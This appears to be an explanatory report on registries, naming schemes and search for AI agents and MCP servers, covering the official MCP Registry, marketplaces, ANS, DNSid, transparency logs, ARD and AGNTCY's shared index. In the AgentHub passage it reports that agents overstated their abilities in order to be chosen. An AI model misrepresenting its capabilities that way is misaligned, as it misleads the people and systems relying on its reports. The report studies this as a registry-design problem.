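The maintainers expect marketplaces and company directories to copy the official registry's entries, add information of their own, and answer searches from users' software, which is not meant to search the registry directly. The project's guide for them, *MCP Registry Aggregators*, suggests copying the data about once an hour and keeping the status of each entry up to date. A marketplace can request only the entries that have changed since it last copied the data. It can also attach its own data to an entry, such as user ratings or the date and result of a security scan, and send the combined record to clients in a standard format.

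This arrangement divides the work sensibly but leaves no single place to search. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) identified 17 marketplaces. The one run by the Chinese search company Baidu had 45,340 entries, and another, MCP.so, had 17,858. Getting most of the popular servers into the official registry is still one of the working group's goals.

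A publisher who wants to reach everyone may therefore have to apply to several marketplaces. For example, GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells developers to publish in the official registry first, then email GitHub's partnerships team to ask to be included in GitHub's registry.

### Registries with tighter control

#### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

An employer that keeps a directory of its own agents can control them much more closely than a public registry can control strangers' servers. Many companies manage their employees' accounts with Microsoft Entra, and Entra Agent ID extends that system to agents. As Singh and colleagues described it in 2025, an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry appears in the company's directory automatically. Administrators can then control its access and manage it from creation to retirement with the tools they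 already use for staff accounts.

Public registries cannot match this because they have to wait for publishers to come forward. The employer also has a direct interest in checking carefully, since its own data is at risk, and it knows which department to ask when an agent misbehaves.

However, the directory covers only the company's own agents. The manufacturer could use Entra to control its purchasing agent, but the supplier's invoicing agent would be in the supplier's directory or in none. Microsoft was planning to link different companies' directories when Singh and colleagues wrote. Even with linked directories, the manufacturer would be relying on the supplier's administrators to manage theirs properly.

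Singh and colleagues did not assess Entra's security because Microsoft had not yet published enough technical documentation. Their description of the product is also too old to show how it works today.

#### Anthropic's directory

Model developers also run curated directories of tools for their own users. Anthropic, which created MCP and makes the Claude models, sets written conditions for its MCP Directory. A publisher must keep its server up to the quality and security standards in Anthropic's directory policy, which Anthropic may change. The publisher must also have a way to receive reports of security flaws from anyone, including Anthropic, and must investigate them with reasonable care.

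These duties continue after admission, and a publisher that neglects them can lose its place. The official registry imposes no such duties and explicitly allows servers with known flaws. A manufacturer could therefore reasonably prefer a tool from Anthropic's directory. But a promise to meet a standard is only as reliable as the checks behind it, and a server that runs on its publisher's own machines can change after any inspection.

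Anthropic has no obligation to list anyone and may remove a server "at any time for any reason". This lets it act quickly against a dangerous server without first proving that the publisher broke a rule. The same discretion would also let it reject a tool that competes with its own products.

Curation may be more practical than the size of the official registry suggests, because most servers have few users. AgentMarketIndex could measure installations for 24,806 listings. The top 200 accounted for 84.9% of installations, and a small team could review that many. These figures are only a rough guide to what people use, because they exclude servers accessed over the internet without installation, and repeated automated downloads can inflate them.

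### How far the designs have been tested

Singh and colleagues compared the MCP Registry, A2A's Agent Cards and Entra Agent ID with two distributed designs, the AGNTCY directory and the NANDA Index. They looked at security, authentication, scalability and ease of maintenance. They conclude that the best choice depends on the setting, with Entra suiting regulated companies that already use Microsoft's systems and the MCP Registry suiting a community built around one protocol. They think central registries are simpler to run but create a single point of failure and tie users to one operator, problems that will matter more as the number of agents grows. In the long run they favour linked registries under shared governance.

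Singh and colleagues based their comparison on design documents. They did not attack any of the registries, measure their performance under load, or time how long a removal takes. Several of them work at Cisco or MIT, and the paper closes with their teams' plan to deploy NANDA and AGNTCY, the two designs it treats most favourably. Its description of the MCP Registry is also out of date. For example, it describes every publisher as signing in through GitHub, but according to current documentation the registry also accepts a key from the publisher's domain. The paper is a useful guide to what each design is meant to do, but its ranking of central against distributed designs is an informed opinion.

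Pautsch and colleagues, mostly at Loyola University Chicago and Purdue University, built a prototype registry called AgentHub. They argue that a registry of agents needs six things: search that fits into automated work, security, open and accountable governance, compatibility between protocols, a visible history for each agent, and evidence for each agent's claimed capabilities.

Two parts of the prototype would fill gaps in the MCP Registry. A publisher can attach evidence to a specific version of its agent, such as benchmark results and the settings needed to repeat them. The prototype's registry also logs every change in an agent's status, with the time and reason, and nobody can edit earlier entries. When a client asks for an agent, the registry must not return a revoked version.

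So far the team has reported results only for search. It set up eight agents in four pairs with overlapping skills and wrote 24 requests, each meant for one agent. It then compared several ways of finding that agent.

| Method | Right agent ranked first | Right agent in top three | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 75.0% | 91.7% | 0.01 seconds |
| Search by meaning | 66.7% | 100% | 0.85 seconds |
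| Both combined | 83.3% | 95.8% | 0.57 seconds |
| Both combined, then interviews with the agents | 73.6% | 98.6% | 101.3 seconds |

Combined search beat plain keywords by two requests out of 24, which could easily be luck. Interviewing the agents took almost 180 times as long as combined search alone and ranked the right agent first less often. Pautsch and colleagues defend the interviews as a way to gather evidence about an agent. They also noticed that agents overstated their abilities in order to be chosen, which is a problem for any registry that relies on what publishers write about themselves.

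The test used eight agents, so it shows little about search among tens of thousands. It also provides no evidence on the main argument for a central registry, because the team had not yet tested whether its checks stop bad entries or how well revocation works. The team planned those tests for 2026.

### Gatekeeping, outages and endorsement

The official MCP Registry gives its operators few opportunities for the favouritism that Mozley and colleagues fear. Anyone who passes the name check can publish, and the charter leaves the ranking of servers to others. Under the terms of service, publishers give up their copyright in the entries, so a dissatisfied group could copy the whole catalogue and start a rival registry. One reason for concern is that PulseMCP, which runs its own marketplace, supplies one of the working group's two leaders.

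Favouritism is a more serious risk in the marketplaces. Most users will see only the servers that their marketplace or model developer chooses to show them. A publisher that Anthropic turns down can still appear in the official registry, but it won't reach Claude users who look only in Anthropic's directory. Competition between marketplaces limits the problem for users who can easily switch, but it does little to help a publisher whose customers all use one product.

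A central registry can also go offline or close. Google Cloud's *Cloud API Registry release notes* (2026) report that on 30 July 2026 Google stopped letting customers use the registry to see a list of MCP servers or turn them on and off. The servers for supported Google services remained available, so agents that already had an address could keep using it.

The MCP project limits the damage from outages by having marketplaces keep their own copies of the registry. If the official registry failed for a day, users could still search the copies, but the copies would not show new servers or removals. Agents would lose access to known suppliers only if they had to look up the address in the registry before every connection. A client that saves addresses avoids this problem, but it needs another way to learn when an address should no longer be used.

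The objection that users will mistake a listing for a recommendation is harder to answer, especially when the registry has "official" in its name. In its terms of service, the registry offers no warranty and urges users to evaluate each server themselves. It also forbids marketplaces to suggest that it endorses them. A careful person may read these warnings, but an agent searching a marketplace won't see them because it receives only the entry.

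Marketplaces could help by attaching the results of security scans, so that an agent can see what each scan covered and when it ran. Popularity is a poor substitute. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found no correlation between the number of security problems and the number of stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The scanner was crude, and when Kraishan checked a sample of its alerts by hand, only 56% were correct. Among servers of similar size and age, the more popular ones did somewhat better, but a manufacturer that let its agent choose the server with the most stars would still gain little protection.

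### Appeals against removal

Suppose the maintainers mistake the supplier's invoicing server for spam and mark it as deleted. Under the moderation policy, the supplier can open an issue on the registry's GitHub page, name the server and explain why it doesn't meet the criteria for removal. Anyone can read the exchange, which puts some pressure on the maintainers to be fair. But the policy sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't provide for an independent reviewer, so the people who removed the entry may also decide the appeal.

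In the meantime, existing customers can still reach the server, but new ones may not find it because marketplaces may drop the entry within hours. Even if the appeal succeeds, each marketplace decides whether to list the server again.

A publisher that Anthropic removes is in a weaker position. It can ask Anthropic to reconsider, but it can't argue that the removal broke the terms, which allow removal for any reason.

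ClawHub, a registry of add-ons for the agent software OpenClaw, has more formal procedures. Publishers can appeal against action on their accounts through a form. Disputes over names go through a separate process, in which staff review the evidence and can transfer the name to its rightful owner or hide the listing. The supplier could use a process like this if somebody else had registered its company name first.

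Pautsch and colleagues warn against "opaque takedowns" and suggest public logs of removal decisions, with community boards to settle disputes. In the MCP Registry, outsiders can usually see that the maintainers have deleted an entry, but the policy does not require the maintainers to record why, so a publisher who wants to appeal may first have to ask for the reason.

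## The case for certified agent names and public logs

No outsider checks an Agent Card that a supplier publishes on its own domain, while a registry operator may reject a supplier that applies. Supporters of certified names want to avoid both problems. The supplier would keep its domain and its files, but a third party would check and certify that it controls the name, then record the registration and every later change in a public log. The third party would have little say over who takes part and could not secretly rewrite the log's entries.

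Certificate authorities already check websites' domain names, and public logs record the certificates they issue. Two proposals would extend this system to agents. The Agent Name Service (ANS) would create a new kind of authority to check agents' names and issue certificates for them. DNSid, from the domain company Identity Digital, would have each agent's owner vouch for it with a digital signature, and would need a third party mainly to keep the log.

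### Registering an agent with ANS

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposed a directory that combines DNS-like names with certificates and works with any agent protocol. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) simplified the names and added the public log. Version 01 of the v2 draft dates from 13 April 2026 and expired on 15 October. The current specification is a set of seven documents. A Linux Foundation committee has overseen them since the foundation adopted ANS on 10 November 2026. The project's website (Agent Name Service, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*) still describes the specifications as drafts under active development, so they may differ from the April design in places.

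Courtney and colleagues describe a case almost the same as the manufacturer's. A company's payment agent has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, and a fraudster with a look-alike domain presents a valid certificate.

Under ANS, the real supplier's agent would have a name like this:

```
ans://v2.1.0.invoicing.supplier.example
```

The number is the agent's software version. The rest is the agent's host name, which stays the same across versions. The supplier would register the name as follows.

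1. It creates its private keys, which it never shares, and sends a request to a registration authority. The request must contain the host name, the version, at least one address where the agent can be reached, and a public key to certify.
2. The registration authority checks that the supplier controls the host name. It uses ACME, the protocol through which many websites get their certificates automatically. The authority picks a random value, the supplier puts it in a DNS record or a file on its web server, and the authority looks for it there.
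3. The supplier gets an ordinary TLS certificate for invoicing.supplier.example from a public certificate authority, or uses one it already has. It also gets an identity certificate for the full ANS name, version included. A private certificate authority issues this one, because the CA/Browser Forum's rules forbid such names in website certificates.
4. The registration authority signs a record of the registration and sends it to a transparency log, which adds it permanently.
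5. The registration authority sends the supplier the certificates and the text of several DNS records, which the supplier publishes.

The most important records would look like this:

```
_ans.invoicing.supplier.example. IN TXT (
    "v=ans1; version=v2.1.0; p=a2a; "
    "url=https://invoicing.supplier.example"
    "/.well-known/agent-card.json" )
_ans-badge.invoicing.supplier.example. IN TXT (
    "v=ans-badge1; version=v2.1.0; "
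    "url=https://log.example/v1/agents/<agent ID>" )
_443._tcp.invoicing.supplier.example. IN TLSA (
    3 0 1 <fingerprint of the TLS certificate> )
```

The _ans record gives the agent's protocol and the address of its Agent Card, and the _ans-badge record points to the agent's log entry. The TLSA record holds the certificate's fingerprint for DANE.

The April draft is inconsistent about the order of the last two steps. In the procedure, the log entry comes before the DNS records, but in the list of registration states, the authority verifies the records before the agent becomes active. Verifying the records before making the log entry is safer, because the entry is permanent and a mistake would otherwise be found only afterward.

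The supplier has to register a new version and get a new identity certificate whenever it changes the agent's software or settings. Courtney and colleagues expect a software kit to reduce this to one command. Old and new versions can run side by side for as long as the supplier likes.

The identity certificate also helps identify first-time visitors. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent presents one when it connects, the supplier's agent learns its ANS name without any earlier arrangement with the manufacturer. The supplier must already trust the private certificate authority that issued the certificate.

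### Bronze, Silver and Gold

Each client decides how thoroughly to check an agent. Courtney and colleagues define three levels.

| Level | What the client checks | What the check adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The TLS certificate | Evidence that the server may use the host name |
| Silver | Also the certificate's fingerprint in DNS, protected by DNSSEC | Protection if a certificate authority has issued a certificate to the wrong party |
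| Gold | Also the agent's entry in the log | Evidence that the registration is on record |

Any client that connects to a secure website already makes the Bronze check, so ANS adds nothing for clients that stop there. Silver requires DNSSEC, which few domains have, and Gold includes all of Silver's requirements. A client can still look up the log entry of an agent on a domain without DNSSEC, but the draft doesn't count that as Gold.

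The levels describe what a client has checked. The registration authority doesn't award them, so the supplier can't truthfully advertise its invoicing agent as a "Gold" agent.

If a client can't reach the log, it falls back to the Silver check and records the downgrade. That is reasonable for an agent checking an order's status. But an attacker who can block the connection to the log can force the weaker check, so a manufacturer's agent should stop instead if it is about to pay an invoice. The supplier can reduce the problem by attaching a receipt from the log, which clients can verify offline, to a file on its own site. An old receipt proves only that the registration was once in the log, and somebody may have revoked it since.

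### What a registration proves

A successful Gold check proves that someone who controlled invoicing.supplier.example declared version 2.1.0 of an agent there, and when they did so. It doesn't prove that the agent behaves well or that the server is running the declared version. Courtney and colleagues leave audits to outside assessors and records of behaviour to scoring services, and they list proof of which code a server is running as future work.

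The fraudster can also register supplier-billing.example, and if it signs that domain's DNS records, a client that checks the name will reach Gold. A basic ANS registration therefore doesn't solve the $50,000 problem that Courtney and colleagues begin with. The manufacturer's agent must start from the right name, or the registration must contain something that links it to the real company. The draft allows for a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code that identifies an organisation whatever domain it uses. But the identifier is optional, and Courtney and colleagues say little about how a registration authority should confirm that it belongs to the applicant.

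Some supporters promise more than this. Sine (2026) is chief strategy and legal officer of GoDaddy, where ANS originated. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine says every business can use ANS to verify who operates an agent, whether its software matches its registered version, and whether its owner or software has changed. Sine gives the example of a supplier that buys a procurement agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products.

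The April design might not catch that supplier. A monitor watches public registration data for a new domain owner, but if the supplier buys the company that owns the domain, the owner on record may stay the same. The supplier is also supposed to register a new version when it changes the agent's instructions, but it won't if it wants to hide the change. The log would still help in a later dispute, because it would contain a dated declaration that the manufacturer could compare with what investigators found on the server.

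### How the log exposes tampering

An operator can add entries to a transparency log but can't remove or change them without leaving evidence. The method relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. If someone changes one character of an entry, its hash changes completely.

Suppose a log has four entries, A, B, C and D, and C is the supplier's registration. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes those two results together. With H for the hash function, this gives:

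```
root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )
```

The operator signs the final hash, known as the root, and publishes it. To prove that C is in the log, the operator gives the client an inclusion proof, which consists of H(D) and the combined hash of A and B. The client hashes C, combines the result with H(D) and then with the hash for A and B, and checks that the outcome matches the signed root. A proof for a log with n entries needs about log₂(n) hashes, so 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte of data, are enough for a billion entries.

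The operator uses a related calculation, called a consistency proof, to show that a new root covers every entry behind an older root. Someone who saved yesterday's root can therefore detect any change to yesterday's entries.

These proofs don't establish that an entry is true. If the registration authority approves an applicant who doesn't control the domain, the log preserves that mistake. A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show one to the manufacturer and the other to the supplier. Each log would pass its own checks, so the companies would discover the deception only by comparing roots.

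Courtney and colleagues suggest publishing the roots on an independent public ledger so everyone can compare them. They acknowledge that one organisation may run both the registration authority and the log, and that their guarantees don't hold if the two collude. The ledger would expose an attempt to rewrite old entries, but not a false registration that the two had agreed on and logged at the time.

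### The reference code

CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June 2026 found mock cryptography in the reference code for ANS. However, the documentation for the mid-June version in the code's public repository, GoDaddy's *ans* (2026), describes software that makes real digital signatures, issues receipts from a working log, and includes a program for verifying them offline. The reviewers may have examined earlier code.

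However, the same documentation describes a serious gap in the code as supplied, which could prove that a registration was in the log but didn't properly check who controlled the domain. The default setting accepts any DNS records, the default certificates come from a self-signed authority, and a real ACME check through DNS was still on a list of tasks for volunteers. GoDaddy describes the default settings as suitable for local development, and companies can replace these parts before deploying the software. The code improves on the April draft in one respect, since it checks the DNS records before it writes the log entry.

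### DNSid

*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) is mainly about establishing who is responsible for an agent, including one that no longer exists. It gives the example of an agent that signs a financial report and then shuts down. Months later, an auditor needs to know which company was responsible for the agent, which key it was using and whether anyone had revoked it. The auditor can't answer those questions from a website's current certificate and DNS records, because the domain may have changed hands. Version 01 of the draft is dated 29 June 2026 and expires on 31 December.

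The supplier would publish one TXT record for its invoicing agent, at _dnsid.invoicing.supplier.example. It consists mostly of pointers to information kept elsewhere.

| Tag | What it provides |
|---|---|
| gi | The domain of the person or organisation accountable for the agent |
| ek | The location of the accountable party's public key |
| ku | The location of the agent's own public key |
| su | The location of the agent's current status |
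| lr | A reference to the agent's history in the log |
| ka | The maximum age of a key |
| fl | Policy flags |
| sg | The accountable party's signature on the record |

The gi tag would contain supplier.example. The accountable party is whoever registered that domain, and it must be a person or organisation, not another agent. This lets a company take responsibility for an agent that runs under somebody else's domain. If the supplier hires a hosting company to run the agent at agent-7.host.example, the record there can still name supplier.example. The supplier has to sign that record, so the hosting company can't make the supplier answerable for an agent without its consent.

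DNSid uses separate keys for the supplier and its agent. The supplier uses its key to sign the DNS record and the log entries, while the agent uses its key to sign messages and to prove its identity when a client challenges it. The agent's key has to be available whenever the agent is running, but the supplier can keep its own key somewhere safer. An intruder who steals the agent's key can impersonate the agent for a while but can't sign a new record that makes somebody else accountable.

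The log records events over the agent's lifetime, beginning with the issue of its identity, which the supplier and the agent both sign. Ihsanullah allows any technology, such as a transparency log or a blockchain, that only adds entries and provides proofs and verifiable timestamps. Old public keys must also remain available in full, because an auditor can't verify an old signature with only a key's fingerprint.

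When the purchasing agent contacts the supplier's agent, it can fetch the record, verify the supplier's signature, and ask the supplier's agent to sign a challenge. It also checks that agent's status and confirms in the log that the supplier issued this identity to the holder of this key.

All of this depends on clients getting the right keys. Ihsanullah requires DNSSEC only when clients want to authenticate the record without relying on certificate authorities. In other cases, clients download the keys over ordinary web connections, so a wrongly issued certificate could still lead them to accept the wrong keys.

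The record also doesn't always reveal the domain owner's name. Owners can often keep their details out of public registration data, and identifying them may take a request to the registrar or a court order. Ihsanullah considers this a privacy feature and calls it "pseudonymity with pierceability". The fraudster could publish a valid DNSid record that names supplier-billing.example as the accountable domain, and the manufacturer's lawyers would still have to find out who owns it.

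### Differences in scope and trust

| | ANS, April 2026 draft | DNSid, June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To tie a declared version of an agent to a domain | To tie an agent to an accountable party, now and in the past |
| Who approves an agent | A registration authority, after checking the domain | The accountable party, by signing the record |
| New certificates | An identity certificate for each version | None |
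| Log | Readable without a login in the public version | May be private |
| Searching for agents | Other services build indexes from the log | Left out |
| Who must be trusted | The registration authority, the private certificate authority, the log operator and the domain system | The accountable party, the log operator, the domain system and usually public certificate authorities |

The ANS log is mainly a check on the registration authority, which might approve the wrong applicant. In DNSid, the supplier signs its own entries, so the log mainly prevents the supplier from later denying that an agent was its own.

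With DNSid, the manufacturer therefore relies on fewer new organisations but gets less independent checking. If the supplier's log is private, outsiders may have no access to it until a dispute arises. In ANS, anyone could watch the public log for suspicious registrations, but everyone has to trust the registration authority to check domains properly. Groundmark, another DNS-based proposal, also has no central registration authority. Like other self-publishers, companies that use ANS or DNSid still depend on a domain registry.

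### What happened with web certificates

Both proposals borrow from a system with a long record of failures and repairs. The best-known failure came in the summer of 2011, when an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one valid for all of Google's sites. Somebody used that certificate to intercept the connections of Gmail users, nearly all of them in Iran. The security company Fox-IT, which investigated the break-in, found about 300,000 internet addresses that had probably encountered the false Google certificate.

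DigiNotar had noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it didn't warn the public and it missed the one for Google. The interception came to light in late August because a user in Iran got a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys Google used. Most other websites had no such protection, and their owners had no way to find out that a distant certificate authority had issued a certificate for their name. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

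Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published as an experimental standard in 2013. When a certificate authority submits a certificate to a public log, the log operator returns a signed promise to include it. Chrome has required such promises for all new publicly trusted certificates since 2018, and Apple introduced a similar rule that year. An attacker who obtains a false certificate must either let it appear in a public log or use it only against software that doesn't require logging.

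In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it in a test. Outsiders later found more certificates that Symantec should not have issued, and in 2018 Chrome stopped trusting certificates from Symantec's old system. By then Symantec had sold the business to DigiCert. Browser makers have since acted against other authorities with poor records. Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from Entrust in November 2024 and from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock in August 2025.

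Logging worked less well for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates covering that address without Cloudflare's permission. Microsoft's software trusted Fina, but Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software did not. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned about them only in September 2025, after someone reported them on a public mailing list.

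Cloudflare had good reason to notice the certificates and even offered its customers alerts about new ones. It admitted that its alerts had not covered certificates for numeric addresses, and that it had too many names and new certificates to review by hand. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. A log helps only if somebody watches it, and Cloudflare, a large security company, failed to do so for a year and a half.

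A small supplier would probably do worse unless it paid someone to watch the log on its behalf. ANS provides for monitors that compare an agent's live DNS records and published files with its log entry, and the April draft sets a target of detecting changed DNS records within 24 hours. These monitors would help if an intruder altered the records of invoicing.supplier.example, but they wouldn't reveal the fraudster's registration of supplier-billing.example, because its live records would match its log entry. To find that registration, someone would have to search the log for names that resemble the supplier's and decide which were harmless.

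ANS also has no equivalent of the browser makers, who could discipline Symantec because most people used their browsers and websites could buy certificates elsewhere. Courtney and colleagues expect ANS to begin with one registration authority and later develop a market of several, overseen by a body like the CA/Browser Forum. Until then, a client that stops trusting the only authority loses the benefit of ANS for every agent. Clients may also skip checking the log, whereas Chrome requires proof of logging. For ANS to have the same effect on a careless authority, the companies that write agent software will have to require log checks and agree on how to remove an authority that fails.

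### The backers and their businesses

GoDaddy, which sells domain names, web hosting and certificates, also wants to run parts of the system it is promoting. Its *Building Trust at Internet Scale* (2025) announced work on its own ANS registry and registration authority, and its *Discover Verified* describes a search service for agents that shows their verification status. Courtney and colleagues separate registration from search so that competing companies can offer search, but a company that does both will have an advantage while the market is young.

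The Linux Foundation says eleven organisations support ANS. According to CircleID, they include Cisco, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Infoblox and Salesforce. Several of these could gain business if ANS succeeds, since DigiCert issues certificates, and Cloudflare and Infoblox have DNS businesses. It makes sense that Infoblox supports both ANS and DNS-AID, because a company could use DNS-AID to publish where its agent is and ANS to certify the agent's name.

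When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to adopt ANS, Infoblox's chief legal officer praised ANS for having "no proprietary namespace and no gatekeeper". ANS does use names that companies already own, but the claim that it has no gatekeeper is harder to accept. A registration authority still decides who passes its admission test, however simple that test may be, and the April draft leaves fees and how to settle disputes to a future paper. The foundation gives ANS a neutral home and a public process for changing it, but it can't make companies choose a registration authority other than GoDaddy's.

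ANS already shows some signs of adoption. The AGNTCY directory can verify ANS identities, and a search tool called ANS Finder has passed the tests for Agentic Resource Discovery, the format for publishing lists of agents and tools. Those tests show that the software works together, but they don't measure whether ANS prevents fraud.

Identity Digital, which developed DNSid, runs domain registries and by its own count has more than 34 million domains, according to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*. In September 2026 it turned the DNSid team into a separate company called Known. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, had joined the project as an adviser in July (Constantin, 2026, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*). Known has since appointed four more advisers to promote the design, according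 to CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity*.

These businesses could profit from some of the design choices. Under DNSid, the supplier can name all its agents under supplier.example at no extra cost, but Ihsanullah also describes giving an agent its own domain and recommends separate domains to keep pseudonymous agents apart. A registry would collect another yearly fee for each of those domains. In ANS, a certificate that names an organisation is optional but raises the agent's identity score. The higher score could be a sensible reward for a more thorough check, but it would also encourage publishers to buy a product that GoDaddy and DigiCert sell.

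## The case for federated search, and for leaving open search out of the standards

ANS and DNSid help the manufacturer check a supplier whose name it already has. When the manufacturer's purchasing agent needs a new source of cardboard, somebody has to search many publishers' descriptions and rank the results. Whoever does this strongly influences which supplier gets the order.

Engineers have taken two positions on such searches that don't fit a simple choice between domains and registries. Supporters of federated search want publishers to keep their descriptions on their own domains and let competing services index them. Several experienced IETF participants think it is too early to standardise search across the whole internet. They want the IETF to work on the smaller problem of how an agent finds the resources of an organisation it already deals with.

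### How Agentic Resource Discovery works

Some of the largest technology companies back Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD). Three authors at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models) published version 0.9 on 28 May 2026, according to API Evangelist, which profiles software interfaces. Southern (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* that GitHub also belongs to the coalition. The current text, *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026), is version 0.91, dated 26 August, and is a proposal.

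The project's introduction, *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, says that a user, developer or administrator now has to find, judge and connect each tool for an agent and maintain each connection, which is manageable only for a handful of tools. Bu and colleagues add that most language models choose a tool by reading every available tool's description, which uses up the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. They would move this work to a separate search service so that the model reads only the few entries that fit its task.

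For the supplier and the manufacturer, the process would go as follows.

1. The supplier lists its resources in a file on its own domain. The *AI Catalog Standard*, on which ARD builds, puts this file at /.well-known/ai-catalog.json.
2. Search services fetch the file and add its entries to their indexes. As specification.website explains, the supplier can also point to the file from its home page and from robots.txt, the file in which a site tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch.
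3. The purchasing agent describes its task to a search service in ordinary words and gets back a ranked list of entries.
4. It picks an entry and checks that the entry belongs to the domain it names.
5. It connects directly to the supplier's agent, using A2A, MCP or whichever protocol the entry declares. The search service plays no part in this step.

In simplified form, an entry for the invoicing agent could look like this:

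```
{
  "identifier": "urn:air:supplier.example:invoicing",
  "mediaType": "application/a2a-agent-card+json",
  "url": "https://supplier.example/.well-known/agent-card.json",
  "representativeQueries": [
    "How much do I owe for my packaging order?",
    "Where do I pay this invoice?" ],
  "trustManifest": {
    "identity": "https://supplier.example/keys.json",
    "signature": "..." }
}
```

The check in the fourth step, which Bu and colleagues call publisher authority binding, compares the domain in the identifier with the identity in the trust manifest. If they don't match, the client should reject the entry. This limits the fraudster to listing entries under its own domain. Without the check, it could put an entry named after supplier.example in its own catalogue, and a careless search service might pass it on.

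Version 0.91 also restates the format in JSON-LD, in which a file declares the vocabularies its terms come from. Packaging companies could agree on terms for box sizes and recycled content and start using them without waiting for a new version of ARD. Search services index the terms they recognise and keep the rest without indexing them. The supplier's box sizes would affect its place in the results only if the service chose to recognise that vocabulary.

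### Who ranks the results

ARD has no central catalogue. The project's general overview, also titled *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, foresees many search services, each with its own policies on trust, ranking and access. Some would aim for quality and others for wide coverage. A company could run its own service for its staff, much as it runs a search engine for internal documents. A service can also refer a client to other registries, so a general service could send questions about cardboard to a packaging directory.

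Each service scores its results for relevance. API Evangelist points out that the specification forbids clients from treating this score as a rating of safety, compliance or trust. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because a language model that sees one supplier with a score of 95 and another with 60 may well trust the first more.

Bu and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence that a search service could use for ranking, including sample queries, the publisher's identity, compliance information and patterns of use. Publishers write the sample queries themselves, so a fraudster can write ones that match a supplier's invoices. Patterns of use are harder to fake, but they favour companies that already have customers, so a new cardboard maker would start near the bottom.

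Web search suggests that competition among search services for agents may be limited. Anyone can publish a web page and anyone can index it, yet Google handles most searches. A US court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. One company could also dominate search for agents if most agents come with its service built in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Who controls whether your AI agents can be found* describes a market already moving toward proprietary directories, whose owners could use their market power against open alternatives.

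Search may be less concentrated among agents than among people. Software can query five services at once and merge the answers, which few people bother to do. ARD also gives all the services a common interface, so a manufacturer that distrusts one can easily switch to another. But both advantages depend on whether the companies that make agents let their customers choose the search services.

A Google employee co-wrote the ARD specification, and Google's cloud division sells Agent Registry, a directory and search service that the company's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* presents as part of the federated network. Google's website-testing tool, Lighthouse, now checks sites for ARD, and *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery* (Southern, 2026) reports that the check will also appear in Chrome's developer tools. Many web developers try to pass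 Lighthouse's checks, so this could spread ARD faster than the specification alone would. Together, these roles give one company influence over the format, how publishers apply it and some of the search results. In August API Evangelist found that ARD had no foundation or charter that might limit its authors' influence, though the project's website has since added a page on governance.

### AGNTCY's shared index

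The AGNTCY project's directory spreads its index across all participants' servers, so no search company has to hold all of it. Muscariello and Polic (2026), both of Cisco, describe the directory in *Agent Directory Service*, a draft submitted to the IETF. Version 01 dates from February 2026 and expires on 28 August.

Each organisation keeps its agents' records on its own server. The servers share the index through a distributed hash table, a lookup table that many computers hold in pieces. Every server has a number as its ID, every index entry has a number as its key, and the servers with IDs closest to a key store that entry. To find the distance between two numbers, a computer compares them bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ:

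```
key of the entry   1011
server A           1001   distance 0010 = 2
server B           0011   distance 1000 = 8
```

Server A is closer, so it holds the entry. Real IDs are much longer. A client that wants the entry asks any server it knows, which directs it to servers closer to the key. The client then asks those servers, and repeats this until it reaches Server A. Each step roughly halves the number of remaining servers, so a search among a million servers takes about 20 steps.

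The index has two parts. One lists the records that claim each skill or field of work, and the other lists the servers that hold a copy of each record. In Muscariello and Polic's example, a client searches for an agent that can process ordinary language and works in finance. The index returns two records for the skill and two for the field, and one record is on both lists. The client then looks up which servers hold that record and downloads it. The record's identifier is a fingerprint of its contents, so the client can detect any change a server has made.

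Publishers sign their records through Sigstore, a service for signing software. They log in with an account at a provider such as GitHub, Google or Microsoft and receive a certificate that lasts only minutes, so they don't have to protect a signing key for years. A client can tell which account signed the record. The supplier would not need its own domain, but it would depend on the account provider to vouch for its identity.

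The search in the example returns matching records in no particular order. Muscariello and Polic do not specify a ranking method and expect reputation systems based on signed records to develop later. Whoever builds the search page or the agent will therefore decide which records come first.

Others have influence before that point. The people who write the list of skills decide what a client can search for, so a maker of compostable packaging will be hard to find if the list has no suitable heading. Publishers choose their own headings and can claim skills they don't have. Administrators decide which popular or important records to copy to their servers, and Muscariello and Polic accept that organisations will disagree about which are important. A small supplier's record may be on only one server, and clients can't fetch it when that server is down. An attacker could set up servers with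 IDs close to the key for a popular skill and leave competitors off that skill's list.

### The NANDA Index

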